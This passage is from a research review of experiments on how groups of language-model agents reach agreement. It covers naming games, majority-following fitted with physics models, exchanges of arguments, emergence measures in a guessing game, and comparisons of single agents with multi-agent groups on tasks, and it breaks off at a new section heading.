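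Shared preferences are a more serious problem, because identical agents with the same favourite name will agree without influencing one another. Bin Tareaf's study shows how easily this can happen. In its standard version, every agent saw ten names in the same order. When each agent received its own ordering, agents using seven of the eight models still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and those using the eighth agreed in only two runs out of three. The shared order had accounted for part of the original speed. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every agent in every round, so this flaw does not affect their results.

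Two kinds of test would help to separate the explanations. To find out whether interaction matters, an experimenter could replace each agent's record of its partners with records from a different run. If the agents still agreed, their shared preferences would be responsible. If they stopped agreeing, their agreement must have depended on their responses to one another. A separate test would be needed to find out where the agents' strategy came from. An experimenter could train a model on text with all discussion of such games removed, which would be expensive, or change the payoffs so that the textbook answer loses points.

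Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version the responder received 40 points for rejecting. Only one of twelve models set its threshold where the new payoffs required. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to about 30 points, roughly the threshold people use in the ordinary game. This supports Barrie and Törnberg's general worry, although the ultimatum game, unlike the choice between Q and M, has a well-known human pattern to imitate.

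### Rates of accepting and rejecting names

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how agents reach agreement in terms of individual exchanges. They used an older form of the game in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and a language model answers yes or no for the listener. If the answer is yes, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If it is no, the listener adds the word to its list unless it is already there.

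Two rates describe the listener. The first, π, is the chance that it accepts a word already on its list, and the second, φ, is the chance that it accepts a word that is new to it. In the classical game π = 1 and φ = 0. Suppose that only two words, A and B, remain in a very large group. Let u be the share of agents that hold only A minus the share that hold only B, and let z be the share that hold both. De Nobili and colleagues derive

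du/dt = ½ z (3π − 2φ − 1) u.

If the bracket is positive, whichever word is ahead increases its lead. Accepting familiar words helps the leader because more speakers propose it. Accepting unfamiliar words hurts it, because agents that hold both words propose each of them equally often, and when A leads, more of their listeners hold only A and can be converted to B. The lead grows if

π > (1 + 2φ)/3.

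A listener that never accepts new words needs to accept familiar ones more than a third of the time, and one that accepts a quarter of new words needs to accept half of the familiar ones. The two rates together have a threshold, as the majority force does in the Curie-Weiss model.

De Nobili and colleagues measured the rates in groups of up to 150 agents while varying the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Mistral 7B behaved almost like the classical game at every temperature. Llama 3.1 8B accepted more unfamiliar words as the temperature rose, and took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest. At the highest temperature, π was about 0.55 and φ began near 0.5, so the bracket was negative at first (−0.35), and the group agreed only after φ had fallen.

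Phi-3 14B fits the formula badly. At the lowest temperature it accepted 75% of familiar words and almost no new ones, which puts the bracket at 1.25, well within the range where the formula predicts agreement. But the agents accumulated more than 30 words each and had still not agreed after 175,000 exchanges, although the paper states that consensus is always reached. At the highest temperature π was only about 0.3 and the bracket was slightly negative, yet the group agreed quickly. De Nobili and colleagues attribute the first result to the agents' long word lists, which the formula omits because it assumes only two words, and suggest that the second reflects the group's limited size. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean the two rates are not enough to predict what a real group will do.

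The wording of the question put to the listener is also a problem, because it asked whether to "add" the proposed word to its list. A model that takes this literally should say no to a word it already has and yes to a new one, the reverse of what the classical game requires. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could change the measured rates, but they did not test any. The program also deletes words automatically after a yes, so Barrie and Törnberg's complaint about discarded names applies more strongly here than to the experiments they criticised.

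### Older models and newer ones

None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024, and De Nobili and colleagues used small models of a similar age. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* appeared in October 2026 but reuses the probabilities that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured on their four models. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models, including some newer ones such as the Qwen3 family and a model trained to reason, but all of them were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

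Even among those twelve, results depended heavily on details of the set-up. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents never formed a convention in the standard set-up, but always did when their instructions described them as self-interested. Groups of Phi-3 agents formed one in 90% of runs when their character was described in a sentence, but in none when the same description appeared as a table.

Newer models might also play differently because they can reason at length before they answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked for the choice first and the reason afterwards, De Nobili and colleagues allowed only a single word, and Bin Tareaf turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode. Some human volunteers in the 2015 experiment guessed partway through that their partner had changed. An agent that realized its partner had changed might treat a mismatch as one sample of the population's behavior and give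 it less weight than the agents in these experiments did.

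## Experiments on majority-following and opinion change

An agent in the naming game learns about the group through one partner at a time. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) instead let each agent see every other agent's choice. Everyone also interacts with everyone else in the Curie-Weiss model, so the researchers could test whether that model's threshold, a majority force of β = 1, applies to language models.

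The group starts evenly divided between two options, named with the meaningless letters k and z. Neither option is better. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and gives it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each one supports. The agent is told that these are its friends and asked which opinion it wants to support, with no request for agreement. It has no memory and does not see its own current choice. Because many models are slightly biased toward one letter, the program swaps the two labels at random between steps.

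De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 simulations per model, each with 50 agents and long enough for each agent to choose about ten times. Groups of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in every run, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Llama 3 70B agents moved towards agreement, but the runs ended before they became unanimous.

### The majority force of language models

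To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose an option at each level of support. They then fitted the Curie-Weiss rule,

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

with β as the only adjustable number. Nine of the ten models followed it approximately, each with its own β. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went somewhat against narrow majorities. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo says that every model tested "obeys the same mathematical law", a stronger claim than the preprint makes.

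The curve also depends on the prompt, so a value of β describes a model together with a prompt. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings on three models. GPT-4 Turbo's curve was much the same with all five, but one wording altered the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula does not fit well. When the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels could not remove the effect.

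It also depends on the size of the group. For most models, β falls as the list of other agents gets longer.

### A second threshold for unanimity

If β is above 1, an evenly split group ends up with a lasting majority. De Marzo and colleagues ask for more, because they count a group as coordinated only when every agent agrees. This requires β to exceed a second threshold, which rises with the number of agents N:

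β ≈ (ln N)/2.

They derive it by comparing the group's random fluctuations with the distance between its usual state and unanimity. Counting dissenters gives the same result. In a unanimous group m = 1, and on the fitted curve an agent still picks the unpopular option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters is then about N × e^(−2β), which equals one when β = (ln N)/2. The threshold is therefore about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

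| What happens | β in a group of 50 | β in a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting majority | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| A lasting majority, but no unanimity in large groups | 1 to 2.0 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Unanimity, reached quickly | Above 2.0 | Above 3.5 |

Between the two thresholds, a group can become unanimous only by chance, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the group's size, N. At β = 1.5, for example, about 93% of a large group hold the popular option. If 50 agents each chose it independently with that probability, all 50 would choose it about 3% of the time, so unanimity would not take long. With 500 agents, it would practically never happen. Above the second threshold, the time to unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N.

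### Critical group sizes

As a group grows, β usually falls while the threshold for unanimity rises. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the two are equal. They estimate it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no critical size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its β was still well above 3.5 in a group of 1,000, the largest they tried.

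These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Science Advances* published the work in August 2026 under the title *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. According to ScienceAlert's coverage of the published version, more capable models can stay coordinated in groups of 1,000 or more, which agrees with the preprint's results for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest model in the preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from June 2024, more than two years before the journal version appeared.

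PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that large groups become unstable and split into smaller factions, but the experimenters imposed this splitting as a rule. In one simulation, they started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and divided any group that was not unanimous when its time ran out, putting the supporters of each option in separate groups. The groups stopped dividing once they were small enough, and one stable group had 25 members, which fits the estimated limit of 30. Under this rule, a single dissenter is enough to divide a group. A group of GPT-4o agents at its critical size of 80 would have about one dissenter on average, and nearly 99% of its members would agree.

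The "human scale" of the title is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose, because reading a complete list of votes is very unlike maintaining a relationship. De Marzo and colleagues also report that the critical size grows exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They fitted that trend to at most eight models. They left Claude 3 Opus out of the analysis of group size because of its cost, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the fit because it had no measured limit.

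### Whether agents misread narrow majorities

Researchers dispute why β falls as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues argue that the decline is related to the social wording of the prompt, because the same models can count. They asked each model which of two letters was more common in a 501-letter sequence, where each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the total. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, and for most models accuracy fell little, if at all, as the sequence grew. On the fitted curve, an agent that identified the more common letter 76% of the time and always supported the letter it chose would have a β of about 6. That is well above 3.1, the threshold for 501 agents, so counting errors of this size are too small to explain the limits.

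In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues instead that β measures how well an agent can read a narrow majority from a long list. He used the same prompt on six models, most of them newer. Agents always followed a 75% majority, however long the list was, and only their response to narrow majorities weakened as the list grew. When he added the exact vote tally to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling as the group grew.

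The test with the tally shows that the form of the information matters, but another of Itkin's controls complicates his explanation. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, β did not fall with group size either. Itkin takes this as support because it suggests that the longer prompt is not the cause. But if GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, it is not simply failing to read the list. Perhaps the model can identify the majority but doesn't reliably do so when asked which opinion it wants to support. That would fit the results of both papers, though neither tests it directly.

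Itkin also defines the limit differently, as the group size at which β falls to 1. He attributes this definition to De Marzo and colleagues, but they place the limit where β equals (ln N)/2. DeepSeek's chat model kept a β of about 1.9 at every size Itkin tried, so he reports that it has no limit. By De Marzo and colleagues' definition, its limit is e^(2 × 1.9), or about 45 agents. A much larger group would still have about 97% of its members on one side, but would not be unanimous.

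The same difference helps explain why Itkin's limit for GPT-4o is about 900 agents, while the original one is 80. He says that his method overestimates β in small groups and that he does not claim to match the original numbers. More usefully, he found no limit for two newer reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, because they followed even narrow majorities so consistently. The limits that De Marzo and colleagues measured may therefore no longer apply to leading models.

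His results also raise a doubt about the fitted curve, on which an agent with β = 1 follows a 75% majority only 73% of the time and one with β = 1.9 follows it 87% of the time. If agents with such low values in fact always follow a majority of that size, a single β cannot describe their response to both narrow and wide majorities.

### Shared preferences that look like influence

Agents can also agree because each prefers the same option. To separate this from influence, *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed agents on square grids of up to 35 by 35. Each agent saw only whether its four nearest neighbours were in state "yes" or "no", and said which state it would like to have. The experiments used three small open models at different temperature settings.

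The analysis fits two numbers to the agents' answers. The log-odds of answering yes are

2(h + Jk),

where k is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no. The coupling J measures the influence of neighbours, and the field h measures the agent's built-in preference for yes. The Ising model on a grid has a phase transition only if h = 0. Otherwise it changes smoothly from order to disorder, without a threshold.

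In all three models, the field h, which represents an agent's built-in preference, was much larger than the coupling J between neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest coupling, about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its field at that temperature was about 2.8. If all four of an agent's neighbours say no, then k = −4 and the log-odds of yes are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still answers yes 94% of the time. Without the built-in preference, it would answer yes only 6% of the time. These agents therefore reach near-unanimity mostly because each one follows its own preference.

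The grids still showed what looked like signs of a phase transition. As the temperature rose, agreement changed to disorder, and the fluctuations in average opinion peaked at intermediate temperatures. In the Ising model, the height of this peak grows as L^1.75, where L is the width of the grid. De Nobili measured exponents of 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral. Phi-4-mini matches the theoretical value, but its coupling was close to zero at every temperature, and a phase transition requires coupling. De Nobili calls the match a coincidence and attributes it to how suddenly the model's preference for yes disappears as the temperature rises.

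Part of the growth may come from the way De Nobili pooled the runs, half of which used swapped labels. At Mistral's peak, the average opinion was close to 1 in one half and about −0.5 in the other. Pooling two such sets makes the measured fluctuation grow with the number of agents even if opinion barely moves within any run. On the largest grid, this alone would give a peak of about 64, compared with the reported peak of about 80.

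De Nobili's experiment does not refute De Marzo and colleagues, who had already found that "yes" and "no" produce a strong bias. They used letters instead and swapped the labels throughout each run, so a fixed preference for one letter would push the group equally in both directions. De Nobili swapped labels only between runs, which leaves each run biased. De Nobili also acknowledges that the results depend strongly on the prompt.

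De Nobili also draws the practical conclusion that agreement among agents is informative only when influence outweighs shared bias. Shared bias does make agreement less informative, but influence does not make it more informative, because agents that copy one another do not provide independent evidence.

### Groups that exchange arguments

The agents in these experiments see only one another's votes, but El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, also let agents give reasons. Most of their groups had 32 agents, who discussed one question for eight rounds. The questions were 40 mathematics problems with two possible answers and 20 political statements to agree or disagree with. Each agent had the worked solution to a different problem for the mathematics questions, and a short profile based on a real person for the political ones.

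1. The program asks each agent for its answer five times and averages the results, which shows how firmly it holds its opinion.
2. Each agent writes a short message that states its position and one reason.
3. The message goes to the agents it is linked to. Each link is either friendly or unfriendly, and the recipient sees the two kinds of message separately.
4. Each agent answers again, using only its profile, the question and the latest messages.

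Testing four small models on 60 questions in ten networks, with four repeats of each combination, produced 9,600 groups, and further experiments brought the total to over 10,000. On the same question, different networks sometimes produced consistently different outcomes, which training alone cannot explain.

El and colleagues predict an agent's next answer with a version of the Ising model. The probability that agent i chooses the answer coded +1 is

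P = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + gᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here sⱼ is agent j's current answer (+1 or −1), and Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly link between agents i and j, −1 for an unfriendly link and 0 for no link. gᵢ is agent i's own leaning on the question, which the researchers estimate from the agent's profile and the question's wording. The curve has the same S shape as the one De Marzo and colleagues fitted, but here each agent responds to its own contacts and has its own bias.

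This formula assumes that unfriendly agents repel as strongly as friendly ones attract. El and colleagues also tried a version with separate strengths for having any link, for friendly links and for unfriendly links. They compared both versions with simple baselines. One predicts that no agent changes its opinion, another leaves out all interaction, and a third draws every agent towards the average opinion of the whole group. Their score gives equal weight to agents that change their answer and agents that don't, so predicting no changes in the next round scores 50%. The table gives scores on random networks not used for fitting.

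| Model and questions | Next round: best baseline | Next round: one strength | Next round: three strengths | Whole run: best baseline | Whole run: three strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 59.2% | 75.6% | 86.3% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 3n, political | 67.9% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, political | 65.6% | 60.3% | 78.8% | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | 53.6% | 51.6% | 80.8% | 61.7% | 69.5% |
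| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 65.3% | 67.8% | 85.0% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 72.7% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 68.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, mathematics | 73.4% | 49.8% | 85.2% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 64.5% | 50.6% | 76.4% | 60.5% | 60.8% |

The version with three strengths predicts the next round well. The textbook version with one strength beats the best baseline only for GPT-4o-mini, and is sometimes no better than chance. The fitted strengths suggest that this is because agents in six of the eight cases moved slightly towards the opinions of contacts described as unfriendly, whereas the textbook version requires them to move away.

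Predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions is harder, and the advantage over the baselines shrinks. On mathematics, it is only 0.1 percentage points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama. For those groups, a forecast that ignored the network and assumed every agent is drawn to the average opinion would be almost as accurate.

El and colleagues also tested newer models in mixed groups of 32 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents. For the next round, the version with three strengths scored 81.9% on political questions and 80.0% on mathematics. For whole runs, it scored 70.4% and 67.4%. It was again the best method, which is some evidence that the approach is not limited to small or old models.

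The fitted rule reproduces the mix of group outcomes better than the behaviour of individuals. The simulated shares of groups that kept, lost or reversed their initial majority differed from the real shares by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for political questions. But the simulated agents changed their minds back and forth more often than the real ones. Repeated runs with the same group, network and question often ended differently, so no rule could predict every group's outcome.

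#### Better mathematics and a political drift

Discussion improved the groups' answers on mathematics. For all four models, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than from a right one to a wrong one. El and colleagues explain this by fitting separate strengths of influence for correct and mistaken contacts. Among friendly contacts, correct ones had more influence in every model. For GPT-4o-mini, the values were 2.29 for correct contacts and 1.98 for mistaken ones.

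The fit does not show that correct agents are more persuasive, because the same equation would result if reading any argument helped an agent solve the problem, for example by giving it a mistake to notice. Suppose a correct friend pulls an agent towards the right answer with strength b + d, and a mistaken friend pulls it towards the wrong answer with strength b − d. This is equivalent to both friends pulling with strength b while each message, right or wrong, adds a push of d towards the right answer. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by sending agents only votes, or by attaching correct reasons to wrong answers.

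Discussion does not always improve agents' decisions. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a follow-up by De Marzo's team in which groups of agents agreed completely on wrong decisions.

On political questions, three of the four models drifted to the right over the rounds. El and colleagues suggest that interaction amplifies biases in the underlying models. This is consistent with their formula, in which a small leaning shared by many agents grows when each also responds to the others. But 20 statements are a small sample of political issues, and the choice of statements and the agents' profiles could affect the direction of the drift.

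### What a good fit can show about mechanism

An S-shaped curve is a natural result whenever agents usually, but not always, side with the majority. Quite different ways of choosing can produce it. Suppose an agent reads only three names at random from the list and sides with the majority of those three. If 60% of the group hold A, it chooses A with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The fitted curve with β = 1.5 gives 0.646. An experimenter would need well over a hundred thousand trials at this level of support to distinguish it from the rule of reading three names. But the two rules produce different group behavior. An agent that reads three names never dissents from a unanimous group, so such agents can become unanimous at any group size. Agents that follow the curve settle with about 93% in the majority and have a critical size of about 20. Testing agents on nearly unanimous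 lists would distinguish the rules, because their predictions diverge there.

A formula's physical interpretation also needs separate evidence. El and colleagues derive their rule by assuming that agents tend to reduce social pressure, but the rule is a logistic regression, which statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes of every kind. A good fit shows that the chosen variables help predict an agent's answer, but not that anything inside the agent corresponds to pressure or temperature. El and colleagues also report that their groups are below a critical temperature, but they found that temperature by simulating altered versions of the fitted equations, not by altering the agents.

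Fitting a model is still useful when it separates explanations that predict different numerical results. De Nobili's analysis separates them by estimating preference and influence together. It shows that a grid can look cooperative even when its agents hardly respond to one another.

Most of the evidence about mechanism comes from changing the agents' situation. In Itkin's experiment, the tally changed how GPT-4o responded to long lists, and in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the yes-or-no labels changed what the agents preferred. El and colleagues propose going further by altering particular links, messages or starting opinions and checking whether the fitted strengths predict how the group then behaves.

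## Experiments on whether a group of agents outperforms its members

A group of agents, like the 101 voters who answered independently, can score higher than its members without any interaction. Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84.

A majority vote is therefore right about 84% of the time, but the gain is merely resultant.

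The gain from voting shrinks when the agents tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each agent is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority is right on almost all the easy questions and only 41% of the hard ones, or about 70% overall, so voting gains almost nothing. Copies of one model probably find many of the same questions hard.

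Measuring what interaction adds requires comparing a group that interacts with the same agents voting independently. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports this comparison from an experiment by Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A single agent scored 67.0%, five agents that debated scored 71.5%, and a vote on the answers those five agents gave before the debate scored 74.7%. The debating group did better than a single agent, but it would have scored 3.2 percentage points higher by voting without debating.

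### A guessing game that requires different guesses

Riedl looked for synergy directly, in a game that a group can win only if its members behave differently.

1. The program chooses a hidden target.
2. Each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50 without seeing the other guesses or knowing how many agents there are.
3. The program adds up the guesses and tells every agent only whether the total was too high or too low.
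4. Each agent sees its own past guesses and the group's results, then guesses again.

Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents narrow the range in the same way, they all guess 13, for a total of 130, then all guess 14, for a total of 140, and keep alternating between the two forever. They would hit the target if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13. Agents that all make the same guess can hit the target only if it is divisible by ten.

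The game can't show that groups outperform individuals, and Riedl doesn't claim it does. The total always lies between 0 and 500, so a single agent that chose the total itself could find any target in at most nine guesses.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules, along with advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character to play, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

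#### The tests for emergence

Riedl calculated the score Ψ using the group's error as the macroscopic variable. Ψ is the information the group's own state gives about its future, minus the information the agents give separately. About 3.5% of groups individually scored significantly higher than shuffled data at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from the pooled groups, whose median score was about 0.07 bits after corrections for chance and steady trends. Scores were significantly above zero in all three conditions, though only narrowly in the third (p = 0.02). More groups passed individually on emergence capacity, the measure of synergy between pairs: 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups told to think about others.

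A group could pass these checks against chance partly because its members repeat themselves. Riedl writes in the main text that the shuffled records preserve each agent's own pattern, but the appendix describes reordering short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which also breaks up each agent's longer patterns. Removing steady trends corrects only part of this problem.

Riedl therefore added a stricter baseline, a simulation of identical agents that always guess the midpoint. When he sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and measured departures from this baseline, only the groups told to think about others showed significant pairwise synergy (p = 0.025). With three categories and only the trends removed, the groups in the other two conditions showed significant synergy, and those told to think about others did not (p = 0.99). Riedl reasonably trusts the stricter baseline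 more, but the results leave it uncertain which instructions produce synergy.

#### Stability and success

Riedl also measured what he calls total stability, which is how well the current guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error, as a share of the error's entropy. It was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive in the third (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴), where agents were instructed to think about others. He concludes that this instruction acts as a control parameter and moves groups from chaos to a stable state.

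The measurement supports the narrower claim that the group's error became more predictable. Nobody disturbed the groups to see whether they would recover, and testing with the instruction either present or absent cannot reveal a threshold. Data from three agents also predicted the error no better than data from the best pair among them. Riedl infers that the agents were mostly aligning with the group's total, much as agents in the Curie-Weiss model respond to the average opinion.

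Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Since e^0.24 is about 1.27, each unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27. This makes sense in the game, where agents need to agree on which direction to move the total but will overshoot if they all move it by the same amount.

The finding is a correlation, because Riedl could not randomly assign synergy or redundancy to groups. He measured both over only the first ten rounds, since groups that struggle for longer have more time to develop complicated patterns. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and he reweighted the rest to compensate. He also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved success by raising synergy, and the result was borderline (p = 0.053).

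#### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped Gemini and Qwen3 groups, but there is little sign that thinking about other agents helped them further. Most Llama 8B groups kept alternating between too high and too low. Results of the tests for emergence also varied by model. Pooled across groups, Ψ was higher than in the shuffled data for Llama 70B and Qwen3 but not for Llama 8B or Gemini, although another test found evidence of emergence for Gemini in two conditions. The measure behind the stability result was not significant for Qwen3.

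Qwen3 agents had the unusual problem of reasoning in circles. An agent would learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then get stuck because no whole number lies between them. Some agents realised that the others might have changed their guesses, but still could not decide what to do. Riedl had to add an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered more than once.

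All these results come from Riedl's own experiments. Riedl and Rosas present the same results in support of their theory, so this is not an independent replication. It is unclear whether anyone else has repeated the game, but Riedl has published the code, so other researchers could.

### Single agents against groups on practical tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of practical tasks. In an independent group, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised group, an orchestrator hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralised group, peers debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also lets peers talk to each other. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model,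 design and task set. Its nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none was released after 2025.

All designs had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning, so each agent in a group could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates for five of the task sets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
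| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

The sixth set consisted of tasks at a computer's command line. A single agent succeeded 34% of the time, an independent group 35% and a centralised group 28%. Across all task sets and designs, the average effect of using a group was close to zero.

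Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether a task divides into parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the first two jobs needed hardly any work, and used its budget on messages about them.

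Most of the gain in financial analysis did not require communication. Independent groups gained 20 percentage points over a single agent, and centralised groups gained 28. Interaction could account for at most the remaining eight points, and some of those may come from a better way of combining the outputs.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The relevant effect is significant when the 260 combinations are treated as separate evidence, but they call it only a directional pattern after accounting for there being just six task sets. The effect that remains significant shows only that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The software and command-line tasks provide better support. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations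 of model and task set there, though each result rests on only 20 tasks. If the rule holds, groups should have less to add as models get stronger.

Larger groups also need more coordination. Kim and colleagues found that doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns, and they expect each agent's share of a fixed budget to become too small beyond three or four agents. That limit does not apply to every model, since Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, they processed the least text per agent in groups of about eight. The total amount of text still rose as the group grew, and these figures do not measure the quality of the applications.

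### How errors spread in different designs

The best-known figures from the study are for "error amplification", an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work errors caused. Relative to 1 for a single agent, Kim and colleagues put it at 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones. By the average success rates that accompany these figures, independent groups failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, so independent groups failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

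Members of an independent group never read one another's work, so it is also misleading to say that errors spread among them. Their mistakes reach the final output unchecked. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

Their counts of particular errors are more informative. Agents lost track of facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent groups, 11.2% in decentralised ones and 8.3% in centralised ones, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Contradictions followed the same order. Agents therefore seem to catch many errors when they review their peers' work, and an orchestrator seems to catch somewhat more. But coordination also caused errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at rates of 1.8% in centralised groups, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrids.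 These averages do not isolate cases where an orchestrator makes a mistake and passes it to every sub-agent.

### Equal budgets and divided evidence

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with groups on questions that require combining several facts. When both could use the same amount of text for thinking, single agents matched or beat the groups. Their theoretical explanation is that if one agent has all the evidence, messages written from that evidence cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. They expect groups to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the group uses more computation.

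Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine studies, including this one and the one by Kim and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single attempt by one agent, and the study had also reported results for repeated attempts without communication. In 53 of these comparisons, the group did no better than the repeated attempts, although most of those 53 wins over a single attempt had been small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the sample cannot show how often groups help in general.

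He also ran his own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 multiple-choice questions, five agents that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%. Voting with a similar budget scored 58.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the debates ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. Someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often after a debate.

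A simple model in the same paper explains why discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards

p* = a / (a + b).

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, p* is 67%, so agents that start at 50% improve and agents that start at 80% get worse. The model assumes that a and b do not depend on how many other agents are right, which is unrealistic for agents that follow majorities.

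Communication is potentially more useful when agents hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents four shared facts that favoured the wrong one of four candidates. Each agent also received two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When the facts were divided, agents chose correctly 7.7% of the time by voting and 18.2% after a debate. In a control where the messages came from unrelated questions, groups scored 24.8%, about what random guessing would achieve, so the higher score after debate does not show a benefit from communication.

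In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned both of its private facts. Most agents began by choosing the wrong candidate, and the debate strongly reinforced this shared mistake. An agent whose four peers also named that candidate abandoned it 4% of the time in a real debate, but 63% of the time when the messages were irrelevant. These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might share its facts more fully.

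### Why groups of agents fail

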